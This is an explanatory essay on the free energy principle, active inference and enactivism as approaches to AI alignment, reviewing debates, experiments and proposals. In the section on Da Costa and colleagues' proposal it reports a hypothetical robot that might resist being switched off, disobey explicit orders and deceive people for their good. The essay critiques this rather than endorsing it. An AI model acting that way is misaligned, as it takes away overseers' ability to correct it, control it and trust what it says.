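The utilities are so close together that P is almost an even split, and B produces an even split. Put differently, B has much more entropy, 0.693 nats against A's 0.056, and this outweighs A's tiny advantage in utility. (The calculation in vV_Vv's comment was different. It averaged the logarithm of Q over P, which gives −2.31 for A and −0.69 for B. Christiano hadn't proposed that quantity, but the objection holds for the divergence too.)

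Multiplying every utility by the same positive number can change the free-energy agent's choice, though it would never change an expected-utility maximiser's. A's advantage in utility is 0.00049 and its disadvantage in entropy is 0.637, so the free-energy agent switches to A only once the utilities are about 1,300 times larger.

The two theories can express the same preferences, as Sennesh and Christiano said, but someone has to choose a scale first, and even then the agents may act differently. A free-energy agent of this kind maximises expected utility plus a bonus for unpredictable outcomes. Another reader had raised the problem without the mathematics, asking why anyone would want a mixture if apples are worth 3 and oranges 1. Under Christiano's formula, P gives apples a probability of 88%, and an agent free to set the odds would take an orange 12% of the time. Sennesh replied by asking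 why someone who wanted only apples would pay for an orange, which didn't resolve the question.

Christiano conceded that his formula favoured actions that generate a lot of entropy, and suggested assigning probabilities to sequences of actions instead of outcomes. In the example, A would then get a probability of 50.01% and B 49.99%. An agent that took the most probable action would choose A, but one that picked at random with these probabilities would choose B almost as often.

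For alignment research, the scale of an agent's preferences matters more than the entropy bonus. If an agent wants paperclips strongly enough, the bonus becomes negligible and the agent behaves like the expected-utility maximiser that people already worried about. Alexander had wondered whether the free energy principle might disprove the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Stuart Armstrong, also an alignment researcher, thought it did not. The principle can account for an agent eating sushi or a hamburger, and for it building paperclips or not, so a separate input must specify what the agent prefers.

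Christiano's translation was clear and only a few lines long. It may also have reduced interest in the theory by showing readers that a goal stated as a distribution was close to a goal stated as a utility function, a concept they already had.

### Byrnes's case and the replies

Five years later Byrnes (2023), who works on the safety of brain-like AI, set out the case against the theory in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*. He accepted several ideas that its supporters emphasise, including that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, predicts what it is about to sense and learns from its errors, and that it interprets the senses roughly as Bayes' theorem recommends. Those are claims about part of the brain and could be false. He objected to the principle as a theory of everything the brain does.

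**The principle is a tautology.** Friston has agreed that it is unfalsifiable, and in an interview quoted by Alexander he compared it with Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics. Byrnes concluded that anything the principle implies also follows from its premises, roughly that an organism keeps itself intact, so he could ignore it unless it made some reasoning easier. He considered Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in the laws of physics to conserved quantities, a tautology worth knowing, because physicists who tried to do without it would keep proving it again by accident. But he had never seen the free energy principle make a specific claim about the brain easier to discuss.

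One commenter parodied this criticism by replacing the free energy principle with Hamiltonian mechanics, a reformulation of Newton's. In the parody, Hamiltonian mechanics is also almost a tautology, applies to both atoms and stars, and is often a more awkward way to think about particles than picturing them in space. Byrnes answered that Hamiltonian mechanics passes his test, because anyone who does quantum mechanics or looks for conserved quantities encounters it. Another commenter had studied the primary sources on free energy without finding a statement and proof comparable to those that textbooks give for Noether's theorem.

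The parody is a fair answer to anyone who rejects a theory only because it is a tautology, since expected utility theory is open to the same charge. But alignment researchers could derive worrying predictions from expected utility by adding one assumption about the goal. The free energy principle would need the same assumption, and then a conversion into probabilities. So Byrnes is right to judge the principle by its usefulness, and the parody doesn't show that it is useful.

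Byrnes also complained that proponents draw conclusions that don't follow from the principle, for example that an organism learns a model of its environment to minimise free energy. The principle would also apply to an organism in a perfectly uniform environment, which would have no need to learn anything. He compared this claim to saying that stars burn hydrogen because of Hamiltonian mechanics.

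**Control systems and RL systems are easier to understand in ordinary terms than in terms of the free energy principle.** A supporter of the principle can describe a thermostat as predicting a constant temperature and making the prediction come true. To show how little this helps, Byrnes asked what would happen if the thermostat's spring were sticky, if the heater could come on only once an hour, or if two thermostats controlled one heater, which ran only when both called for heat or whenever either did.

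Suppose two thermostats control one heater. One switches on at 18 degrees and off at 21, and the other switches on at 20 and off at 23. If the heater runs only when both are on, the room cycles between 18 and 21 degrees. If it runs when either is on, the room cycles between 20 and 23. Anyone who follows the switches can work this out in a minute. Anyone who starts from the description in terms of predictions has to translate it back into switches first.

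Leventov agreed that calling a thermostat an active-inference agent was unhelpful, though he didn't think it was wrong. He argued that ordinary control theory is incomplete for brains and large neural networks, which grow or learn instead of following a design, and that nobody knew what architecture the first human-level AI would have. A theory that covers every architecture could therefore be useful. This is the best argument for generality in the exchange, and it resembles early alignment researchers' reason for using expected utility. But a theory that covers every architecture because it rules none out can't help predict the dangers of any of them. Byrnes preferred to describe each part of a system according to what it does, and saw no more need for a single theory of AI systems than for one covering both the shoulder joint and the kidney.

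Byrnes's second example was a lizard that seeks out warm places when it is cold and cool ones when it is hot, because its brain runs an RL algorithm that rewards it for doing so. Leventov objected that imposing RL on a lizard was no better justified than imposing active inference, and that active inference is more general because it includes RL as a special case. Byrnes replied that he had stipulated that the lizard's brain really runs RL, which someone could confirm by tracing its connections, and Leventov acknowledged that he had missed this. In June 2026 Byrnes revised the example to name a particular textbook algorithm.

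**Prediction and action are different problems.** When a prediction fails, a brain or a program can observe what actually happened and use it to correct every detail of its model, but a failed action doesn't reveal which action would have worked. Byrnes concluded that the brain must use at least partly different methods for the two, even if one equation covers both. Leventov replied that perception exists to guide action, so researchers should study the two together. That is compatible with Byrnes's point, since different methods can work closely together.

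**People can want something without expecting it, or the reverse.** Byrnes added this objection in December 2024 and called it common sense. Suppose the lizard with the 80% forecast lives in a shady valley, where it is in the sun only 20% of the time. If its model used 20%, then after feeling cold it would put the chance that it was in the sun at 3%. But because the model also has to represent the lizard's wish for warmth, it uses 80%, and the lizard ends up at 33%, which is wishful thinking.

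A philosophy blog that Alexander quoted had raised a version of this problem, arguing that someone who reaches for a slice of pizza because they represent it as already in their mouth will have trouble finding it on the plate. The blog proposed keeping separate distributions for beliefs and goals. The formula for expected free energy already has both, with q for what the agent predicts and p* for what it prefers, so an active-inference agent can distinguish wanting from expecting. The objection still holds against the popular claim that a desire simply is a prediction, because calling the second distribution a prediction is only a misleading choice of words.

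Byrnes was bothered in general by the ambiguity of "prediction". A weather-forecasting computer produces a signal now that will match a later one and improves its model when the two disagree, while a thermostat does neither. Leventov thought that this objection repeated an old dispute in the philosophy of mind about whether minds work by representing the world, and that Byrnes should have read more of that debate. Even so, if "prediction" includes what a thermostat does, then the term, like SilasBarta's "model", is too broad to be useful to anyone examining an AI system's internals.

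### The neurons that played Pong

Byrnes had asked for a claim that was easier to discuss with the theory than without it, and Leventov offered DishBrain as an example. In this system, living neurons controlled a simplified version of the video game Pong. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022), which Friston co-authored, describes the experiment.

The researchers grew neurons from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip covered with electrodes. Eight electrodes signalled the position of the ball. Activity in other areas moved the paddle up or down, depending on the area. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same predictable burst, at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received unpredictable stimulation at 5 pulses a second for four seconds, and then the ball set off in a random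 direction. If neurons act to avoid unpredictable input, they should learn to hit the ball even without a reward in the ordinary sense.

Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes of play with the following 15 in 399 sessions. Of these, 239 used living cultures that received information about the ball. The rest were controls, including chips without cells, cultures that received no information, and a computer simulation with random paddle movements. Only the cultures that received information about the ball improved. The human neurons did worse than the chips without cells at first but ended up doing better than all the controls.

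A second set of 486 sessions varied the feedback. Some cultures got the usual stimulation. For others, a miss led to a silent pause before the game restarted. For the rest, the ball bounced back after a miss and play continued. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved over time, so information about the ball was not enough by itself for them to improve.

The improvement was small. A LessWrong reader who went through the figures noticed that a typical rally still lasted only about one hit, and WNYC's *Brain cells in a lab dish learn to play Pong* also reported that the cells never got very good at the game. Byrnes doubted that they had learned it at all. When the reader pressed Leventov about this, Leventov said he had only skimmed the paper.

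Even if the cells learned, that would not show that the free energy principle explains how. The feedback for a hit was more predictable than the feedback for a miss, but it also had a different frequency and lasted a fortieth as long. Neurons might respond to any of these differences. Takuya Isomura, a neuroscientist at the RIKEN Center for Brain Science in Japan, said in Scientific American that it was not yet clear whether the cells were seeking predictability or reacting to something else in the signals. A better test would keep the frequency and length of the stimulation fixed and vary only its predictability.

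One of the paper's own results is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of the neurons' activity as a stand-in for surprise and expected it to rise after unpredictable stimulation. It did, but it reached a higher level after the silent pauses, which contained nothing unpredictable until the ball reappeared. They cautioned that disorder inside a culture need not match disorder in its input. If the two don't match, entropy is a doubtful measure of surprise as the theory defines it.

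Leventov conceded that a form of RL without an external reward would explain the cultures equally well, because it makes the same predictions as active inference at that scale. He preferred active inference for its generality. The experiment therefore shows that someone used the theory to devise an experiment, but not that the theory is needed. This still partly answers Byrnes, who had asked for any concrete case in which the theory helped.

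Later work makes it more plausible that cultures can learn but does little to explain why. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, had neurons steer towards the source of a simulated smell. They tried about 1,300 ways of setting up the signals, over 4,000 hours, and found 12 with which the cultures learned consistently. With those setups, the cultures did better than a standard RL program given the same amount of practice. The success rate of about 1% suggests that the details of the signals matter a great deal, and the free energy principle doesn't supply them.

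### Whether a boundary makes an agent

Jeff Beck, another participant in the discussion of Byrnes's post, accepted the charge of tautology but defended the research. He argued that its purpose is to define an agent, and that a definition is supposed to be a tautology. Informal ideas can hide contradictions. Mathematicians once thought it obvious that any property defines a set, until Russell's paradox showed otherwise, and the ordinary notion of a belief might have a similar flaw.

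Beck also thought that RL defines agents badly, because behaviour alone doesn't separate an agent's goals from its beliefs, an ambiguity that a LessWrong commenter had noticed in simple controllers. The free-energy approach instead identifies an agent by the statistics of what crosses its boundary, meaning what it senses and does. Beck suggested that this could also make AI safer, and other supporters have developed that idea into full proposals.

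This defence comes closest to what alignment researchers wanted, since agent foundations research also seeks good definitions of agents and beliefs. Byrnes replied that someone who understands a robot's algorithm can predict what it will do without deciding whether it has beliefs. He would still be interested in a definition that counted him as an agent and excluded rocks and flames. The principle alone doesn't provide one. Leventov said it applies even to a rock, whose temperature is an inference about the temperature outside. Byrnes expected active inference to at least exclude a thermostat, but Leventov included that too.

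The boundary in Beck's definition is a Markov blanket. If the weather can affect a windowless room only by warming or cooling its walls, then someone who knows the temperature of the walls learns nothing more about the room from the temperature of the street. The walls are a blanket. In symbols, with μ for the inside, η for the outside and b for the blanket,

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b)

Friston argued that such blankets should arise wherever things affect only their near neighbours. If a system has a blanket and meets some further conditions, an observer can interpret its inside as holding beliefs about the outside. Most of the academic dispute is about whether real systems have blankets and what follows if they do.

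The early mathematics had problems, so readers who found the notation inconsistent in 2018 had some reason to. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) found that Friston's papers used two Markov blanket conditions, neither of which implies the other, and that three of the six steps in one of his main arguments failed. It noted that the criticism did not apply to later papers, which made a different claim about the most likely internal state instead of the actual one.

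Philosophers and cognitive scientists then attacked the interpretation. Raja and colleagues (2021) called the method a trick, because a researcher can draw a Markov blanket around a system after the fact and describe whatever it does as inference. Bruineberg and colleagues (2022) argued that Friston's followers had confused a statistical tool, the blanket as the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined it, with a physical boundary. The neuroscientist Gomez-Marin, in *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, agreed and warned that a framework meant to explain everything in principle may explain nothing in practice. According to *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), generality is still the central complaint.

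Supporters gave several answers. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, questioned the distinction between the two kinds of blanket. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accepted it but saw a continuum between useful descriptions and real features of the world. Critics had also objected that some interesting systems have no blanket. Ramstead replied in *One person's modus ponens* (2022) that nearly every system with enough variables has one, at least in a weakened, "soft" sense. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) argues that critics raise a valid objection to fixed blankets, but that blankets can move and change along with the things they enclose.

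Ramstead's reply preserves the principle's scope but undermines Beck's definition, because if almost everything has a blanket, having one is no sign of being an agent. Ramstead and colleagues come close to agreeing when they write that anything coupled to something else holds a model of it in a "very trivial sense". They deny that the theory mistakes a description for reality, because they say it describes systems that themselves behave like maps of their surroundings, but by that account a rock is also a map.

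There had been few direct tests of the dispute before *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026), which examined a simulated chemical reaction. The reaction forms spots that grow, divide, compete for a shared chemical and die, so they look like good candidates for having blankets. Pearson measured how statistically dependent the inside of a spot and its surroundings are, and whether that dependence disappears once the state of the boundary is known, as it would if the boundary were a blanket.

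| What the observer knows about the boundary | Remaining dependence between inside and outside, in nats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| The concentrations of both chemicals there | 0.061 |
| The flow of both chemicals across it | 0.130 |

Knowing the flow made the dependence between the two sides stronger, because the flow depends on the difference between them. Heat passing through a wall works the same way. If someone can tell from the heat flow that a room is 10 degrees warmer than the street, they can work out the room's temperature from the street's.

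A thicker boundary did work as a blanket. Given the state of a band about as wide as the spot's radius, the inside gave almost no further information about the outside. But the same was true of disks that Pearson placed in the gaps between spots, and an even thinner band was enough for those. So the blanket came from the way chemicals diffuse, and an observer couldn't use it to tell a spot from an empty patch. The test covered one chemical system at single moments in time, and the spots' history might contain a better blanket.

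Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots. It rose as a spot approached division and fell afterwards, which was the pattern he was looking for. But two fixed equations for the chemicals determine everything the spots do, and neither contains a belief or a prediction. Anyone who tested whether an AI system has beliefs by checking that its free energy behaves as expected would have to conclude that the spots have beliefs too.

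## Active inference as an approach to alignment

Most of the dispute over free energy was about brains, lizards and rocks, but some supporters also applied active inference to AI systems. Of these applications, alignment researchers were most receptive to one about language models.

### Language models and the missing half of the loop

"Simulators", a widely read LessWrong post from 2022, proposed thinking of GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, as a simulator that can imitate any character in a text without having goals of its own. Kulveit and rosehadshar (2023), in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, argued that a simulator is nearly the same as the predictive model that active inference attributes to the brain. Both predict their next input and learn from their errors. But an active-inference agent also acts to make its predictions come true, while the simulator view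 assumes that the model never acts on anything.

The argument starts by rejecting that assumption:

1. A model's outputs change the world of text. People post them online, carry out the plans in them and pick up their phrases, and other programs act on them.
2. Some of this text becomes training data, so what later models read depends on what earlier models wrote.
3. In 2023 this loop was slow and full of gaps, because developers trained models only occasionally and on old data.
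4. Developers have good reasons to tighten it, for example by training on live data or giving models memory and internet access, because up-to-date models are more useful.
5. With a tighter loop, training can reduce errors in two ways. It can fit the model to the text, and it can favour computations that have already made the text fit the model.

Kulveit and rosehadshar called the first step "borderline obvious", were moderately confident that the loop would close, and labelled the consequences speculative. They expected models to become more aware of themselves, because a model that influences its own inputs predicts better if it can recognise its influence. They also expected models' beliefs to change the world to match those beliefs, even if the models have no goals. For example, if a model finds a good way to explain a formula, people learn the explanation in chats and repeat it in papers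 and blogs, and training on those papers reinforces the same computation in the next model.

A simple calculation shows how people and models can influence each other's language. Suppose people use the newer of two spellings half the time, and a model uses it 90% of the time. Each year, people move a tenth of the way towards the model's rate, and a new model learns from equal amounts of human text and its predecessor's text. After a year, people use the new spelling 54% of the time and the model uses it 70% of the time. Both eventually settle at about 57%, a change of about 7 percentage points for people and 33 for the model.

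This is a feedback loop, but it falls well short of active inference because nothing in the spelling example chooses an output for its effect. The text is already fixed during a training run, so training can only reward computations that predict it. A computation that shaped the text earlier has an advantage only if the new model contains or rediscovers it. This selection could add up over many generations, but it would probably be weak.

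Janus, who wrote "Simulators", agreed with the argument. In the comments on *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, Janus reported not having known about active inference when writing "Simulators" and having since merged the two pictures. Kulveit also took the idea to machine-learning researchers in a workshop paper, *Bridging Predictive Minds*, which concluded that language models fit active inference except that they lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results. In a 2024 episode of the alignment podcast AXRP, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he discussed what might follow from closing that loop.

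About fifteen later posts link to *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, the latest from July 2026. Several are about how models represent themselves, and at least three are by the post's own author, Kulveit. A reader who nominated the post for LessWrong's yearly review wrote that its content now seemed obvious but hadn't at the time. So the field did adopt a concept from the post, which is the third step of uptake, although much of that use was Kulveit's own.

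### The loop in 2026

The loop did tighten, partly by the routes Kulveit and rosehadshar had listed. Language models now work as agents that use tools, read the results and keep notes. For example, *Tycho* (2026) describes agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that play ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar grid games. One agent plays, and another writes a program that predicts how the game will respond. When a prediction fails, the player calls on the second agent again. The system acts, observes what happened and corrects its model of the world during play, much as active inference describes. But it stores what it learns in a file and leaves the language model itself unchanged.

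An agent in a closed loop doesn't necessarily learn anything useful from it. *Bridging Inference-Time Scaling and Episodic Memory with Action-Centric Graphs* (2026) tested four language models on household, science, planning and tool-use tasks. Plain agents succeeded 26.2% of the time on average. With Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes down what went wrong and tries again, the average fell to 20.8%.

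Reinforcement learning makes the prediction harder to judge. The 2023 argument was about training that reduces prediction error, whereas RL rewards results, such as code that passes its tests, whether or not the model predicted them. RL does select outputs for their effects, which didn't happen in the spelling example, but it selects them by reward rather than by prediction error. Christiano's formula could turn that reward into a preferred distribution, but this would only restate the RL description.

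If today's models know more about themselves than GPT-4 did, that is weak evidence for the argument, because developers also train models to describe themselves and reward them for acting effectively. For a cleaner test, researchers could train a series of models only to predict text, adding each model's outputs to the next one's training data, and compare it with a series that gets the same amount of text from an unrelated model. If the argument is right, models in the first series should learn more about themselves and pull their text further towards their own habits. Nobody seems to have run such a test.

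### Copying people and then changing the results

In the discussion of Byrnes's post, Jeff Beck had defended free energy as a way to define an agent. He also proposed a way to train one. He worried that an RL agent told to end world hunger might do so by killing everyone. His alternative replaces the reward with a record of what people do and what happens as a result.

In one approach, researchers first observe people making decisions in some area and estimate the joint distribution of their actions and outcomes. The decisions should be acceptable but needn't be ideal. The researchers then train an agent to reproduce that distribution, so that on average it behaves as the people do. Finally, they train a second agent to produce better outcomes while keeping the distribution of actions the same.

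Suppose six weeks in ten are dry, and a crop does well if farmers water it in dry weeks and not in wet ones. The farmers water in four of the dry weeks and one of the wet weeks, so they get seven good weeks. A second agent that also waters five times can get nine good weeks by watering only in dry ones, but it can't get ten, because that would take a sixth watering. Beck acknowledged that some outcomes would be out of reach, and suggested moving towards better ones in small steps and retraining each time.

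The appeal of making an agent match human behavior is that it won't divert the whole river, because no farmer ever has. But this protection depends on what counts as one action. If an action is typing one letter, the agent could match human letter frequencies exactly and still write almost anything, including instructions for a crime. If an action is a whole message, the agent can never send a new message, even a useful one.

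Byrnes liked the goal of an AI that acts in typically human ways and can still do research, but he objected that most human actions are invisible, such as recalling a memory or deciding what to think about. Even visible movements are hard to record as actions, because an observer has to distinguish deliberate movements from those caused by a jostle or a gust of wind. His second objection was that an AI that invents a new gadget produces an outcome that appears nowhere in the human record. He also thought that understanding the world better than people do would require trial and error, as in reinforcement learning.

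Beck's reply was mostly about how the two frameworks relate. He said that free-energy and RL agents can be translated into each other with a suitable choice of reward and inference method. He considered the free-energy version more useful when someone has observed behaviour but doesn't know the reward or beliefs behind it. This gives the designer a different starting point, but it doesn't explain how to record thoughts or copy discoveries that nobody has made yet.

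Nobody appears to have built Beck's agent. Developers of language models arrived at something similar without his theory, so the resemblance doesn't count as uptake of active inference. As Levine explains, training a base model reduces a KL divergence, in this case between the model's predictions and the text people wrote. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and satisfy users, and often penalise it for drifting too far from the behaviour it copied. Written reasoning also makes some human thinking visible, so Byrnes's first objection is weaker for text than for recorded movements. His second objection still applies, and developers have used RL to go beyond what people wrote.

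### Well-being as model evidence

The fullest proposal came from researchers associated with Friston and VERSES, a Vancouver company that employed him as chief scientist. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) sets out a plan for AI that learns a model of the world, including models of the people in it. In active inference an agent's model contains its preferences, so an AI that had learned a person's model would also have learned what that person wants and could act to bring it about.

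The paper defines well-being as

well-being = ln P(d)

where P(d) is the probability that a person's own model gives to the data that person has received. Harm is the same quantity with a minus sign, which makes it the surprisal. For the lizard with the 80% forecast, feeling cold is a harm of 1.43 nats and feeling warm a harm of 0.27. A helpful robot would move the lizard somewhere warm.

But if the lizard lives in the shady valley and has learned to expect sun only 20% of the time, feeling cold counts as a harm of 0.42 and feeling warm as a harm of 1.08, so the robot would keep it in the shade. Da Costa and colleagues allow agents to learn their preferences from experience, so the same problem applies to people. Someone who has come to expect poverty or pain would count as well off while it continued. A designer could keep wants separate from expectations, but would then need another way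 to find out what the person wants, which was the original problem.

The paper also argues that active inference makes agents cautious. The divergence term in the expected free energy penalises plans that risk outcomes the agent considers very undesirable. The penalty can be small, though. Suppose the preferred distribution gives a disaster a probability of one in a million. A 1% chance of disaster then adds only about 0.08 nats to a plan's expected free energy. The agent would accept that risk in return for a 0.1-nat reduction in ambiguity, about a seventh of the uncertainty in a coin toss. A designer can make the agent more careful by lowering the preferred probability, but the caution then comes from the designer's choice of number.

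As an illustration, Da Costa and colleagues express Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics in these terms. The First Law, which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm, becomes a preference for low surprisal in the people around the robot. The robot would learn the Second Law, obedience, because ignoring orders usually causes harm. It might learn the Third, self-protection, because it has to exist to help.

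Da Costa and colleagues' proposal leaves open the problem of keeping a capable system under human control. Their robot gives preventing harm priority over its own survival, but it might believe that switching it off would harm people. It would then have the same reason to stay switched on as Omohundro's chess-playing robot, which couldn't pursue its goal once switched off. Da Costa and colleagues say that their robot would disobey explicit orders if that made people better off, and they acknowledge that it might deceive people for their own good. They suggest limiting its powers until it understands people well enough.

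They present all of this as unfinished, and call the alignment part "necessarily conceptual" because nobody has built an active-inference agent that can learn another agent's quite different model. The paper includes no experiment and seems to have drawn no detailed reply from alignment researchers. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) also bases an account of alignment on active inference, because one free-energy function covers perception, learning and action.

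### AXIOM

A later revision of the roadmap by Da Costa and colleagues pointed to a working system as evidence that parts of their plan were practical. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, presented a program that learns simple video games from the pixels on the screen. It has no neural network and builds its model from four parts:

- One part groups pixels into objects.
- Another sorts the objects into types by colour and shape.
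- A third describes movement as a set of simple patterns, such as a ball in free flight.
- The last learns when objects switch patterns and when the player scores, for example when a ball reaches a paddle.

Each part adds a new component when the existing ones explain an observation badly. Every 500 frames, the program tries merging components. This way, after a few penalties at different points along the bottom of the screen, it can learn to expect a penalty anywhere along the bottom. To choose a move, it simulates possible futures and scores each by the expected reward plus how much it would learn about the game (information gain).

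Heins and colleagues designed ten games for the test. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) describes them as simplified Atari-style games. They compared AXIOM with two strong RL systems, BBF and DreamerV3. BBF learns which actions lead to reward without building a model of the game, while DreamerV3 learns a model and trains on play simulated with that model. Each system had 10,000 steps per game, and the table gives average total reward over ten runs.

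| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

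AXIOM beat both BBF and DreamerV3 in six games, tied for the best score in two and came last in Cross and Drive, although the paper's text says it did at least as well as they did in every game. It used between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model took 18 milliseconds a step, compared with 135 for BBF, but planning added at least 250, so BBF was faster overall.

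The last column matters most for judging active inference. Without the information-gain term, AXIOM plans for reward alone, like an ordinary model-based RL agent. That version scored higher than the full one in eight of the ten games, though many of the differences were small compared with variation between runs. It beat both rivals in nine. Heins and colleagues explain that curiosity can lead the agent into informative situations where it loses points. This behaviour also counts against the claim that minimising expected free energy makes an agent cautious.

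Merging components mattered far more, and AXIOM also uses a free-energy calculation to decide when to do it. Without merging, the score in Hunt fell from 206 to 48. AXIOM's built-in assumption that the world consists of objects moving in simple ways probably helped a great deal too, since the games fit it closely. Heins and colleagues say that people engineered assumptions like this one and that AXIOM can't yet handle games as complex as Minecraft or those on Atari.

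People can read AXIOM's model, which is its more interesting feature for alignment. A researcher can plot where the model predicts rewards and penalties, and see that it predicts a penalty where the player misses the ball. When the colours of the objects changed halfway through a game, AXIOM's performance dropped and then recovered, and setting it in advance to identify objects by shape prevented most of the drop. But none of the tests involved a person's preferences, an instruction or an attempt to switch the program off. They also don't show whether the model would stay readable in a system as capable as a large language model.

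### After VERSES

VERSES promoted AXIOM to investors as better than Google DeepMind's best game-playing models. Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Investor presentation summary* reports the company's claim that an outside firm, Soothsayer Analytics, had validated that AXIOM played 60% better and learned seven times faster. Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Status update summary* (2026) reports that key founders had left by February 2026. The company was applying AXIOM to ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that Tycho's language-model agents play. It had revenue of $417,932 in a recent quarter and hoped to earn its first substantial revenue from portfolio management.

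On 18 June VERSES (2026) announced that it would stop all AI research and development, citing limited capital, the state of its product and the time it would need to earn revenue. It had spent four months trying and failing to raise money, merge or sell assets. Friston resigned, as did the president and the chief technology officer, who had disagreed with the board over matters including unpaid wages. The Cboe Canada exchange suspended trading in the shares the next day, when the company was worth about C$3.7 million, according to Stockwatch's *Verses AI suspended by Cboe* (2026). This doesn't refute active inference, since a company can run out of money for many reasons, but it does mean that alignment researchers were not alone in declining to invest in it.

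Academic work has continued. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) addresses a question that Friston and colleagues left open in a 2022 roadmap: how to build the individual agents in their planned network of cooperating intelligences. In October, *JAXbounce* (2026) introduced a Pong-like benchmark meant to take active inference beyond environments with only a few variables, which suggests that the usual test problems were still small. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) followed in November.

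Some of the new work is closer to the systems that alignment researchers study. *Active Inference* (2026) examines whether the theory can characterise the agency of AI systems, and *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) applies it to how AI agents get the context they need. Levine's September introduction to AI safety for mathematicians also presents active inference as a way to extend a predictor from perception to action.

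## Enactivism: a theory that denies the problem as alignment research states it

The designer of an active-inference agent has to supply its preferences, just as the designer of an RL system has to supply a reward. Enactivists think a machine built this way is not an agent, because an agent must have goals of its own, and a goal that somebody gives a machine is not the machine's own. Alignment researchers ask how to give a capable machine the right goals, and an enactivist would reply that nobody can give a machine goals of its own.

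### Why sugar matters to a bacterium

The theory began in biology. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined "autopoiesis", or self-production, for what they thought all living things have in common. Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch set out an enactive theory of mind in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), and Thompson and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo developed it in the 2000s. Other theories are also called enactivism. *Living systems*, a paper critical of this one, distinguishes it from views that stress the interaction of organism and environment but give self-production no central role.

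A common example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. It swims straight for a while, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. If the sugar concentration has been rising, the bacterium swims for longer before it tumbles. Suppose it covers 20 micrometres a second, and swims for two seconds when the concentration is rising and one second when it is not. One run towards the sugar and one away then leave it 20 micrometres closer after three seconds. So far this is only a feedback loop, like a thermostat's.

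But the sugar also feeds the reactions that build the bacterium's membrane, sensors and the motors that make it swim, and these bring in more sugar. This circle is called autopoiesis, in which a network of processes keeps regenerating its own parts and separates itself from its surroundings. Operational closure is the more general property that every process in a network depends on another process in it and supports another. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, gives the example of a cell. Metabolism makes the cell's molecules, controlled conditions inside the cell let proteins fold into working shapes, and transport across the membrane, which uses proteins that metabolism made, maintains those conditions.

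The circle is also precarious, meaning that each of its processes runs down without the others. An unplugged thermostat stays intact, but a bacterium whose metabolism stops soon falls apart.

Di Paolo pointed out that self-production (autopoiesis) alone is all or nothing. If a cell burns one unit of fuel a minute and dies when it runs out, it is just as alive with 3 units left as with 40, so autopoiesis doesn't explain why 3 is worse. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, the ability to detect a drift towards death and act against it. Enactivists call the result sense-making. A bacterium responds to sugar as good and to poison as bad because of how each affects its self-production, and sugar counts as food only because something can live on it.

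Whether this produces goals is debatable. Maturana and Varela themselves called living things machines and denied that organisms have purposes. A critic can accept the chemistry and still ask why a system that tends to keep itself going should count as wanting to keep itself going.

Byrnes wanted a definition of an agent that included him and excluded rocks and flames. The free energy principle didn't provide one, but enactivism does. A rock isn't an agent because it lasts without doing anything to maintain itself. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, but it isn't an agent either, because it doesn't make its own wick or avoid draughts.

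### Why enactivists reject the free energy principle

Friston argued in 2013 that autopoiesis follows from his analysis, in which any system with a Markov blanket and a stable long-run pattern appears to maintain itself. Some of his followers later described enactivism as a special case of the free energy principle. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) see some common ground between the two but note that Di Paolo and others have raised severe objections.

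One objection is that a thing can last without producing itself. A crystal forms by itself in a solution, has a definite shape and persists, but it doesn't regenerate the processes that formed it. Friston's conditions pick out things that last, so they don't distinguish cells from crystals.

Enactivists also deny that an organism's boundary is a Markov blanket. Operational closure concerns which processes keep which others going, whereas a blanket concerns which variables carry information about which others. Radiation can reach the inside of a cell without passing through anything the cell controls, and the cell's processes may still support one another. The membrane is one of those processes, so it belongs to the network it encloses. Pearson's chemical spots illustrate the problem with treating blankets as boundaries, since the blankets around them looked no different from blankets around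 empty patches.

Enactivists disagree with Friston most deeply about the role of an organism's history. Friston assumes a system settles into a pattern of spending a fixed share of its time in each state. A frog will never be a tadpole again, so no such pattern covers its whole life. Enactivists think organisms acquire new needs and norms as they develop, and that a theory of agents has to explain this.

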